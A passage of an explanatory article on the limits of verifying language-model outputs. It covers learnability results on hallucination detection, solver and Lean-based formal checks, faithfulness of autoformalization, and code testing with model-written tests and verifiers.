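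The labels also have to cover the statements in question. Suppose we add every statement of loan arithmetic to the bank's months, and a machine labels all the arithmetic but none of the months. The adversary can play the same game with the months as before, and the detector still fails. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a related result. Their learner sees examples of a true language and of a harmful one, and has to identify the set of strings that are in the true language but not the harmful one. The harmful strings act as negative examples, but they don't include everything outside that set, and for some collections every learner fails. (Their learner has a further handicap, since a string shown as true may later turn out to be harmful as well.)

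True statements can sometimes replace labelled falsehoods. If the examples include "the bank charged 7% in its 13th month", a detector with the rule that the bank had one rate per month can mark statement 13 as false. In general, suppose the domain includes the negation of every statement, and every candidate contains exactly one statement from each pair. Then no candidate can be a proper subset of another, because the larger one would have to contain both a statement and its negation. Every such collection meets Angluin's condition, so detection from true examples is possible.

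The impossibility result therefore matters most for sources that record only what happened. Court reports, for example, list the rulings that courts made but include no record that a case invented by a language model does not exist.

### Right in the end, or right on average

The limit criterion sets no deadline, so even a successful learner may take arbitrarily long, depending on the order of examples. Johnson (2004) makes this point in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, an article on how psychologists had misapplied Gold's theorem to children. He also doubts that the impossible cases matter in ordinary life. He notes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, but this causes no trouble for actual calculators.

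Judging one fixed statement in the limit is trivial, because the detector can call it false until it appears among the examples and make only finitely many wrong guesses. A verifier that worked this way would be useless in practice, since it would reject every true answer it hadn't already seen. The theorem is about certifying that a model never outputs a falsehood, and it does not directly limit the false acceptance and false rejection rates of a verifier that judges answers one at a time.

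*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to those rates. Its learner sees random true examples and has to classify both true and false statements with a low average error. The paper restates a known result that this is possible exactly when the finite intersections of the candidates have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of statements that these intersections can split into true and false in every possible way. For the bank, it is 1. The intersection of any two candidates is again a candidate, and no candidate contains month 20 without month 10.

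The learner accepts every month up to the latest one it has seen and rejects the rest. It never accepts a false statement. After n random examples, the chance that it rejects the next true one is at most 1/(n + 1) on average, because the next example is no more likely than any other to be the latest of all n + 1. With 99 examples, the average false rejection rate is at most 1%. So a verifier trained only on true examples can work well on this collection, even though no detector succeeds on it in the limit.

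The bank is an unusually favourable case, though, because the candidates are nested, so seeing month 12 guarantees that months 1 to 11 are also true. If any finite set of statements could be the truth, an example would reveal nothing about other statements, and the learner could only reject whatever it had not seen. The 1% figure also depends on the true answers the verifier will face following the same distribution as the training examples. A checker trained on records of large banks may later face many more questions about small ones.

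The detector still fails even if it is allowed to tolerate some errors. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only have to identify when the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) similarly studies generators that may keep making errors at a limited rate. If the bank stopped after month n, all but n of the model's infinitely many claims are false, so the same adversary defeats even a detector that only has to distinguish a model with no errors from one that is wrong 99% of the time.

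Drawing the examples at random doesn't help either, if the checker must still be right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their results carry over to random data, using techniques from Kalavasis and colleagues, who strengthened a 1988 result by Angluin. For any learner and any collection of languages that is not identifiable, there is a distribution of true examples on which the learner names a wrong language infinitely often with probability at least 1/3.

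A learner can learn more from correct examples if it knows something about their distribution. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a learner that can compute, for each candidate language, a lower bound on how often each of its members will appear. With this knowledge, it can learn any computable family of languages with probability one, because a statement's absence from the examples becomes evidence that it is false. If statement 13, when true, makes up at least one in 1,000 examples, the chance of not seeing it in 10,000 examples is at most about 1 in 22,000, so the learner can fairly conclude that it is false. Kapur and Bilardi showed in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* that a learner with no knowledge of the distribution can learn from random examples only the families that it could learn from every order of examples.

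Real detectors rely on assumptions of this kind. SelfCheckGPT (2023) samples several answers from a model and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error, which assumes that true answers recur while false ones vary. The theorem allows any G, including models that repeat the same mistake every time, so it doesn't rule out such a method working well on actual models. Methods that estimate verifiers' error rates from their votes must also assume something about how the verifiers' mistakes are related.

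### Who has to supply the negative examples?

Karbasi and colleagues describe the negative examples as expert-labelled and conclude that their results underscore the "critical role of human feedback". *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this reading, stating that detection becomes possible "once expert-labeled counterexamples are supplied". But the proof only requires the labels to be correct and to cover the domain, so it holds whether they come from human experts or another source.

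One can also infer, though Karbasi and colleagues do not say so, that machines can produce some of the negative examples. If the loan function returns 883.33 where the formula gives 860.66, the failed run is a negative example for the claim that the function computes the payment. A counterexample that refutes a formula is also a negative example. Among the methods that learn from negative examples, Karbasi and colleagues cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which uses a proof checker to determine whether a proof is valid.

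Machine-made labels have to meet the same conditions as human ones. A failed test shows that the function is wrong only if the test expects the right value, and failing to find a proof doesn't refute the claim. Machines can label only claims they can run or formalise, so a negative example for the claim about the bank's rate still has to come from a record or from someone who knows the rate.

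## What can logic and formal proof settle?

A formal check compares an output with rules that a computer can apply mechanically. The rules may be as weak as a date format or as strong as the axioms of mathematics. Stronger rules catch more errors, but a person or a model must first translate the output into the language of the rules, and the check can't establish whether that translation is right.

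### From format rules to proofs

| Check | What an acceptance guarantees | What a rejection guarantees | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or type check | The output is well formed | It breaks a rule of form | A schema or a programming language |
| Arithmetic or unit check | The equation holds, or the units match | It fails, or they don't match | Arithmetic and tables of units |
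| Satisfiability solver | The claim follows from the stated rules and facts | The claim contradicts them | A policy, law or manual put into logic |
| Planning validator | The plan reaches the goal in the described world | An action is impossible there, or the plan misses the goal | A description of the actions and their effects |
| Proof assistant | The theorem follows from the axioms | This proof fails, though the theorem may still be true | Axioms and a library of definitions |

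The first two checks, of units and arithmetic, need little translation. A unit check rejects a distance in kilograms but accepts one that is ten times too long. An arithmetic check would catch that error if the answer included the calculation. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding the first error in a written proof, uses SymPy to check equations that contain only numbers and a proof assistant to check more complex claims.

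A satisfiability solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. To test whether a claim follows from some rules and facts, a program uses the solver to search for values that make the rules and facts true but the claim false. If none exist, the claim follows. The program then searches for values that make the rules, facts and claim all true. If none exist, the claim contradicts the rules and facts. Often both searches succeed, which means the rules and facts neither prove the claim nor rule it out.

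A planning validator checks that each action in a plan is allowed in the current state, then updates the state before checking the next one. At the end, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal. A plan for delivering a parcel fails if the truck leaves before the parcel is loaded. The validator depends on a description of the world, often in the planning language PDDL, and a language model may have written that description. If the description is wrong, even an exact validator tests the plan against a different problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 96.1% of language models' translations into PDDL were syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

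Proof assistants such as Lean offer the strongest guarantee. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from earlier results. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs a good task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, so retrying does not lower precision the way it does with an imperfect verifier, as long as the theorem stays the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning, contrasts such a kernel with a learned judge, whose acceptances are only probably sound.

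A rejection by the kernel is much weaker evidence than an acceptance. It shows only that one proof failed, and refuting the theorem would take a proof of its negation. Lean lets authors fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder and gives only a warning, so before relying on an acceptance, a system has to confirm that the finished proof contains no placeholders.

### A refuted claim and a false premise

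Amazon sells a solver-based tool that checks chatbot answers against ordinary policy text. Language models translate a company's policy into logical rules, and then each answer into premises and a conclusion. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* illustrates this with a park's admission fees. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can also pay part of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total.

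Suppose a chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is enough in the low season without credits. The discount lowers the $37.50 fee to $22.50, and the processing fee and tax raise the total to $35.75. The solver refutes the claim because no situation satisfies the rules, the premises and the claim together.

In An and colleagues' example, the chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough and does not mention credits. The solver finds a counterexample in which the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays $35.34 in total. It also finds a case without credits in which the money falls short, so it reports that the answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. Two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the answer valid.

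Now suppose the visitor is 60, and the chatbot writes, "As a senior, you pay $35.75 in the low season without credits." The translation lists "the visitor is a senior" as a premise. The price follows from that premise and the policy, so the solver accepts the answer, although this visitor gets no discount. The policy defines seniors as over 65, so the solver would report a contradiction if the premises also included the visitor's age. A solver can expose a false premise only when it conflicts with a rule or another premise.

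A proof doesn't show that its premises are true, which matters most when the premises come from the model being checked. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a solver that tests whether a radiology report's diagnosis follows from its findings. If the model describes a shadow that isn't in the image, a diagnosis that follows from the shadow will pass. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, gets its facts by asking true/false questions about the document, and a wrong answer would enter the logic as a fact. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) identifies the premises behind each step of a model's reasoning, which at least gives a reader specific premises to check.

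### How often does a policy check go wrong?

An and colleagues tested Amazon's system on a benchmark with known labels. The system accepted 169 of 1,131 correct statements and 10 of 558 incorrect ones, giving a false rejection rate of 85%, a false acceptance rate of 1.8% and a precision of 94.4%. They emphasise a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that wrong approvals made up only 0.6% of all decisions, but a system that rejected every statement would score 100% on this measure.

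Acceptance by the solver multiplied the odds that a statement was correct by about 8. Acceptance by a plain language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, multiplied them by about 6. The judge's precision was 92.7%, less than two points below the solver's on this benchmark, and it accepted 55% of the correct statements, compared with the solver's 15%. But the solver also returns the rules behind a verdict, and experts can review the translated policy once and reuse it for many answers.

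The ten wrong approvals probably came from translation errors or incorrect benchmark labels, since errors in the solver's logic are very rare. Amazon's system tries to catch translation errors by having three language models translate each answer and using the solver to compare the results. With a single translation, the false acceptance rate was 4.8% and the system accepted 28% of the correct statements. Requiring all three to agree cut both figures by about half or more. Agreement does not help when all three models misread a sentence in the same way.

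### What does a proof certify?

A Lean proof certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the sentence that someone wanted to prove. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show this with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) They give three versions in Lean, where K is the set and f the function:

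- Version A assumes that K is compact and nonempty and that f is continuous on K. It concludes that ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x), so a single point x has the largest value.
- Version B has the same conclusion but omits the assumption that K is nonempty.
- Version C keeps all the assumptions of version A but swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion: ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean's type checker accepts all three. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact but contains no point x. Version C is true of every function, continuous or not, since x can be y. A model could prove it in a line, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof, but the result would have nothing to do with maxima.

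The word "nonempty" doesn't appear in the English sentence either. Version B is closer to the sentence's wording, but version A is closer to what a mathematician means by it, so a translator has to know the field's conventions as well as the text.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested how well automatic checks catch such errors by altering correct Lean statements according to fixed rules, for example by dropping an assumption. Type-checking caught 11.4% of the altered statements, trying to prove each statement caught 41.2%, and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. (The paper's abstract gives the 41.2% for type-checking, but its results table gives it for proof attempts.) Their own method generates claims that should or should not follow from the English sentence, then uses Lean to test which ones follow from the formal version. It caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the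 faithful ones.

This result needs some caution because the paper defines a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to an accepted reading. Any two theorems that Lean can prove are provably equivalent, since each holds whatever else one assumes, so version C would be faithful under a literal reading of the definition. The method presumably works in practice because it allows only 30 seconds of fairly simple proof search, which is often too little to prove a hard theorem from scratch.

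### How many translations that compile are faithful?

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this gap on 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. The task was to translate each statement into Lean without proving it. The books contain no official Lean versions, and a statement can have several good translations, so Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it compiled and two language-model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

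Their own system was a GPT-5.2 agent that could request drafts from a specialised model, search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. It produced compiling translations for 198 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). One of the other 67 was a translation of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. The textbook assumed that the matrices were invertible, but the translation did not include this condition. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity.

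An expert reviewed a random sample of 70 translations that the judges had accepted and confirmed 67 as faithful. Three reviewers checked all 67 translations that the judges had rejected, and the majority confirmed 54 as errors and found 13 faithful. If the expert's rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 138 (70%) of the 198 that compiled were faithful. On that estimate, the judges accepted about 9% of the unfaithful translations and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones. The judges also agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 statements from an outside system, Harmonic's Aristotle. The human reviewers also made mistakes, as Lean checks showed that the majority had passed at least three unfaithful translations.

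The agent's use of error messages explains much of the gap. For agents with no other tools, access to Lean's feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were rejected by the judges rose from 9 to 76. When an agent keeps editing until the compiler accepts its statement, some edits fix the syntax and others change the meaning. Retrying is harmless when a model searches for a proof of a fixed theorem, because the retries can't change the theorem. Among agents with feedback, long runs were a warning sign, as the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

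### When a judge's rejections stop meaning errors

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model, and rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and 7 to both.

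Language models did this review, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own translations. Zhang and colleagues first tested the procedure on 69 rejections with human labels, where it found 47 of 57 real errors. If it missed errors at the same rate among the 54, the true number of errors there would be about 5 instead of 4.

GPT-5.2 need not have become a worse judge for this to happen. Let p again be the generator's accuracy, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is

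(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p·r].

If a verifier rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones (r = f = 0.1), 79% of its rejections are right when the generator is right 70% of the time, but only 8% are when the generator is right 99% of the time. The measured rates fit this account. The two newer models produced about 432 compiling translations, and 39 of these (9%) had rejections that the review attributed wholly or partly to the judge. This is about the same as the false rejection rate for the older agent.

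A developer who used GPT-5.2's rejections to clean the newer models' training data would therefore discard about 50 translations without a confirmed error to remove 4 bad ones. The formula applies to any verifier with a nonzero false rejection rate, so a team that upgrades its generator has to measure again how often a rejection is correct. Nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so the number of bad ones among them is unknown.

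### Wrong steps are harder to translate

A low average rate of translation errors can hide a much higher rate among incorrect proof steps, the only steps that can be falsely accepted. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and returns feedback in English. Experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The rate over all steps was about 3.5%, less than a fifth of the rate for incorrect steps.

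The most common cause was automatic repair. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions no longer matched and the Lean statement would not compile. The system then edited the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve errors. Lean can verify the corrected step without testing what the student wrote.

When the translation was faithful, the system accepted only one incorrect step. It had classed that step as a repetition of a known fact, and it does not verify such steps. It also marked 40 of 1,020 faithfully translated correct steps as wrong, mainly because it failed to find a proof or the student had not stated the type of a variable.

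Other translators have the same tendency. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single numbers, symbols or steps in written proofs. For example, in a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they changed the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would contain 2x = 16 and fail Lean's check. The seven models they tested mostly failed to carry such changes over into Lean, and often restored the original. Models that learn from correct proofs can evidently fill in what a proof should contain, which is useful for proving theorems but a drawback when the aim is to find errors.

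LeanSide shows students an English translation of each Lean statement so they can spot mistranslations. The students' judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the mistranslated steps. This check works when the person who wrote a step is available to say what it meant.

### Can a system check its own translation?

Most remedies use a language model to judge whether the translation is faithful. In the system by Wang and colleagues, a Lean result counts as evidence only if a model scores the translation as faithful to the original step. On 350 olympiad problems, the system gave the right verdict (the first wrong step, or that the proof was correct) 81.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 72.3% of the time when it judged the proofs directly. Formal evidence therefore helped, but its use still depended on a learned checker.

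Such gates are still unreliable on hard material. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts mark which phrases of a mathematical text correspond to which parts of its Lean version, and where the two differ. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding the differences, scored 47.8% on a measure that combines how many it found with how many of its reports were right. When the experimenters removed the context needed to judge some translations, it recognised only 28.2% of these cases as undecidable. Human-written reference translations also contain errors. One official translation in an established benchmark covered only complex vector spaces, although the textbook meant real ones too, and later annotators corrected it.

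Another approach asks the language model easier questions. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) considers the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One translation requires a certificate from both sides and a signed token, a second requires only the certificates, and a third accepts any valid credential. A company enforcing the rule needs a translation at least as strict as the intended meaning, while a customer relying on it needs one that promises no more than was intended.

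A solver orders the translations from strict to lenient. To find a rule safe to enforce, the system starts with a strict translation that the language model judges sufficient and moves towards more lenient ones. At each step, it asks the model only whether the extra cases that the next translation allows still satisfy the sentence. Only a wrong "yes" can let through a request that the sentence forbids, since a wrong "no" leaves the company with a stricter rule than necessary.

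In 20 security rules that experts judged, this method always chose a safe translation, while a majority vote among translations chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases. Asking the same model about each translation separately also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every translation. With only 20 rules tested, the method's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Acar and Goldweber found 3 unsafe choices in a further 152 rules, and there may be more, because they inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged.

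Sometimes the sentence being checked is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool for medical-device requirements, which usually have no official formal version. The tool translates each requirement into formal terms several times and uses disagreement between the results to expose ambiguity. A person can then decide what the requirement should mean.

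### Stating the property and its bounds

Translating a claim into logic is less of a problem when the claim is formal from the start and its limits are published. For example, a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Such a proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program that never crashes may still compute the wrong answer. A reader can see these limits from the stated property, whereas the label "verified" alone would suggest a much broader guarantee.

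### What probability can a formal check support?

A claim that has passed a sound check can be false only if the translation was unfaithful or a premise was false. Therefore

P(false | accepted) ≤ P(unfaithful translation | accepted) + P(false premise | accepted).

Both terms on the right are rates among accepted outputs, so a developer has to measure them on accepted outputs. The logic contributes almost nothing to the error, so a more reliable solver or kernel would barely change the total.

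Amazon's system shows how a formal score can mislead. It gives an answer a "confidence" of 1.0 when all three translations agree, so the score measures agreement between translators. Every answer that the system accepted at its strictest setting had this score, but 5.6% of them were wrong, which makes their calibrated probability about 0.94. Treating a refusal as a probability of zero would be a larger error, since 64% of the statements that the system did not accept were correct. It refuses answers that contradict the policy, answers that the policy leaves open, and answers that the system fails to translate, so a developer who wants calibrated scores has to separate these outcomes.

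Logic cannot settle some claims, such as the bank's rate in March 2019, unless someone supplies the answer as a premise. Without that premise, the check produces no score, and a default such as 0.5 would be the developer's guess.

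## What can running code settle?

A computer can check a program without a translation step because the program is already written in a language the computer runs. If a developer calls a loan function with 10,000, 6% and 12 months, the Python interpreter computes the result without using a language model. Execution is therefore an external check on what the program does with a given input, but it can't establish whether the program should do that.

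The code around the interpreter can also have bugs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because the script that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Where does the expected output come from?

Running a program gives its actual output for any input, but the expected output in a test must come from elsewhere. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the test oracle or acted as one, and sorted them by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. In 35 studies, this was a written description of the program, such as its documentation. In 17 it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was only the model's own knowledge. The other 14 relied on a person's criteria, a second implementation or an earlier version.

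Tests from different sources can look identical. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that decides whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A test that expects "no" may come from the calendar rule, from a model's memory, or from running the function and copying its answer. If the function wrongly returns "yes", a test copied from it expects "yes" and passes. Such a test can catch later changes to the function but not a bug that is already there.

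### Checks that need no expected output

Some checks apply regardless of what the right output is. The simplest looks for crashes and type errors. It requires no knowledge of the program's purpose, but most wrong answers don't cause a crash.

Property-based testing is more demanding. The tester states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. Language models can now propose the rules, with mixed results. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz and DeVoe (2025) built an agent that inferred rules from the code and documentation of Python packages, tested them, and reported violations as bugs. On manual review, 56% of the reports were valid, as were 86% of the 21 highest-ranked reports. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Agents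 that wrote property tests from the documentation found between 42.1% and 83.4% of them, depending on the model.

Metamorphic testing dates from 1998. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes it, the tester runs the program on a source input, changes that input in a set way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. One relation can be used for millions of automatically generated tests. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the relation is only a necessary condition for correctness. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows either correct output, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

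Both methods depend on the rule being true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes the source of the relations as the method's perennial weakness, because people usually guess them, mine them from data or crowdsource them. Optimisation problems are a rare exception because their mathematics provides any number of proven relations.

### Testing the loan function

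Take the textbook and flat-rate versions of the loan function, which return 860.66 and 883.33. A tester who doesn't know the right payment can still apply these checks:

| Check | Textbook formula | Flat rate |
|---|---|---|
| The function doesn't crash at a rate of 0% | Fails (divides zero by zero) | Passes |
| Doubling the loan doubles the payment | Passes | Passes |
| The balance is zero after the last payment | Passes | Fails (overpays by about 280) |
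| Refinancing the balance after one month leaves the payment the same | Passes | Fails (falls to 879.17) |

The third check tests a property with a short script. The script starts with a balance of 10,000, and each month it adds 0.5% interest and subtracts the payment. With payments of 860.66, the final balance is 5 cents because of rounding. With payments of 883.33, the borrower overpays by about 280.

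The second and fourth checks are metamorphic relations. Doubling the loan doesn't distinguish the two functions, because flat-rate interest also doubles, but refinancing does. After one month of flat-rate payments the borrower owes 9,166.67, and the flat-rate function charges 879.17 a month to pay that off over the remaining 11 months. If the function were right, the payment would still be 883.33.

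These checks can also reject a correct function. The textbook payment on 20,000 is 1,721.33, but twice 860.66 is 1,721.32, so the doubling relation must allow a one-cent difference. The balance and refinancing checks also assume that "6% a year" means 0.5% a month. If the user meant the effective annual rate, both checks would reject a function that returns the right payment, 859.93.

### Comparing independent programs

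Another approach is to have a model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If the task allows only one correct output for an input and two programs return different outputs, at least one of them is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a bound. Let E be the probability that a randomly sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on that input. Two outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, so I ≤ 2E. If 40% of the programs charge the same flat rate and the rest use the right formula, E is 0.4 and I is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A developer who observes this rate of disagreement can conclude that at least 24% of outputs are wrong. Disagreement gives no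 upper bound on E, because if every program charges the same flat rate, I is 0 and E is 1.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on the MBPP and HumanEval tasks, using ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. For GPT-4o, the detection rate on MBPP rose from 40% with two programs to 81% with 50. On MBPP tasks where the programs didn't disagree, the average error rate was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks, so someone who treated unanimous agreement as near-certainty would be badly overconfident.

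*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) points out that such comparisons depend on the assumption that wrong programs differ from one another. Mughal and Bilal therefore consider several programs by one model weaker evidence than programs developed independently by different people.

Valentin and colleagues also say that their method never produces false positives, but this assumes that each task description has only one correct reading. A program that returns 860.66 and one that returns 859.93 may each be correct under a different reading of "6% a year", in which case they disagree because the request is ambiguous.

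### When a model writes the tests

If no simple property or relation is available, a model can write complete tests, including expected outputs. Many of these tests are wrong. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests from task descriptions alone, then ran the tests on solutions known to be correct. Only 35% to 70% of the tests passed, depending on the model and benchmark. The most common fault, in 28 of 100 invalid tests they examined, was expecting behaviour the description didn't ask for. Such a test might require a function to sort a list in place when the description only asks it to return a sorted list.

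Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, found that nearly 20% of model-written tests for six Java projects did not compile and almost 43% failed when run. Some of those failures may have exposed real bugs, since nobody had established that the projects were correct. The compiler catches compilation errors automatically, but a wrong expected output is harder to notice because the test runs normally.

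Taherkhani and colleagues try to remove wrong tests without a reference solution. Their method, ConVerTest, has these steps:

1. The model writes the inputs and function calls for a set of tests, without expected outputs.
2. It completes each test several times, and the system keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several solutions, asks itself questions about each one, and revises it.
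4. The system runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of solutions in the group. It takes a solution from the top group as the reference and discards every test that this solution fails.

Four solutions that pass the same nine tests would score 9 × 2 = 18 and beat a lone solution that passes 12. Voting in step 2 helped raise the share of valid tests to 51–77%, and the comparison with solutions raised it to 84–91%. The filter kept 89–96% of the valid tests.

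These results look similar across models, but the filter's false acceptance rate differed. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, only 51% of the tests were valid before filtering, and the published figures imply that the filter kept about 10% of the invalid ones. For GPT-5-Mini on the other benchmark, 77% were valid before filtering, but the filter kept about 60% of the invalid ones. The final suite was still 84% valid because GPT-5-Mini had written fewer invalid tests. The filter probably accepts invalid tests because a model that misreads a description can make the same mistake in both the test and the solution, so the two agree. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with language-model verifiers, which missed a larger share of the errors when the generator was strong.

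Agreement between tests and solutions can also make rejections more trustworthy. CASCADE, a tool by Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), looks for mismatches between code and its documentation. A model writes tests from the documentation, and the tool runs them on the existing code. A failed test could mean that either the code or the test is wrong, so the model also writes a new implementation from the documentation. The tool reports a problem only if the new version passes a test that the existing code fails and does not fail any test that the existing code passes. In open-source projects, CASCADE found 13 previously unknown mismatches, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

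### Bugs that the tests miss

Even a test suite whose expected outputs are all correct can pass a wrong program if none of its inputs trigger the bug, as in the resampling experiment on HumanEval. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, using 1,840 competition problems and an average of about 37 wrong submissions per problem, all from human contestants. When models wrote 50 complete tests per problem, the suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions. They caught every wrong submission on fewer than 10% of the problems.

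Ma and colleagues found that the errors of language models cluster tightly, while human errors vary much more. Test suites built mainly from model output missed human-written bugs far more often than model-written ones. Such suites also miss model-written bugs. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses model-generated inputs and computes the expected outputs with a correct solution, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

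Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than adding independent tests would, because similar tests tend to miss the same bugs. If each test catches a given bug with probability p and the tests are independent, n tests catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, 50 independent tests would almost certainly catch it. Ma and colleagues approximate the effect of correlation by replacing n with an effective number of tests, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. With ρ = 0.1, 50 tests are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and catch the bug 85% of the time. A thousand tests are equivalent to 9.9, and the effective number never exceeds 10, so detection levels off at 89%. Ma and colleagues saw the same kind of plateau in their experiments.

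They did better when they showed the model correct and incorrect human solutions to guide its choice of inputs, and computed the expected outputs with a correct solution. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, but caught all of them on only 32.6% of the problems. Both steps need reference solutions, so someone without an oracle can't use this method.

### Verifiers that reject everything

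False rejections can be just as common. Yin and colleagues asked agents (models that can use tools and run code) to write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug in a software project. Each agent saw the instructions and environment but no reference solution. Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases that included alternative valid solutions, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat.

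All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On average across tasks, their verifiers failed to accept 30% to 79% of valid solutions and failed to reject 4% to 21% of invalid ones. For GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, the figures were 33% and 5%.

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, and they accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. The averages therefore describe individual verifiers poorly, since about a third were useless and the rest rarely rejected a valid solution. Verifiers that reject everything also make the false acceptance rate look better, because they never accept a wrong solution.

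The agents could have noticed this by testing their verifiers on a valid solution, and they did run such tests. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why the tests hadn't helped. In eight cases the agent never got a valid solution to pass but submitted the verifier anyway. One of these verifiers, for a credit-card task, had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set used that look-up, so the verifier rejected every one.

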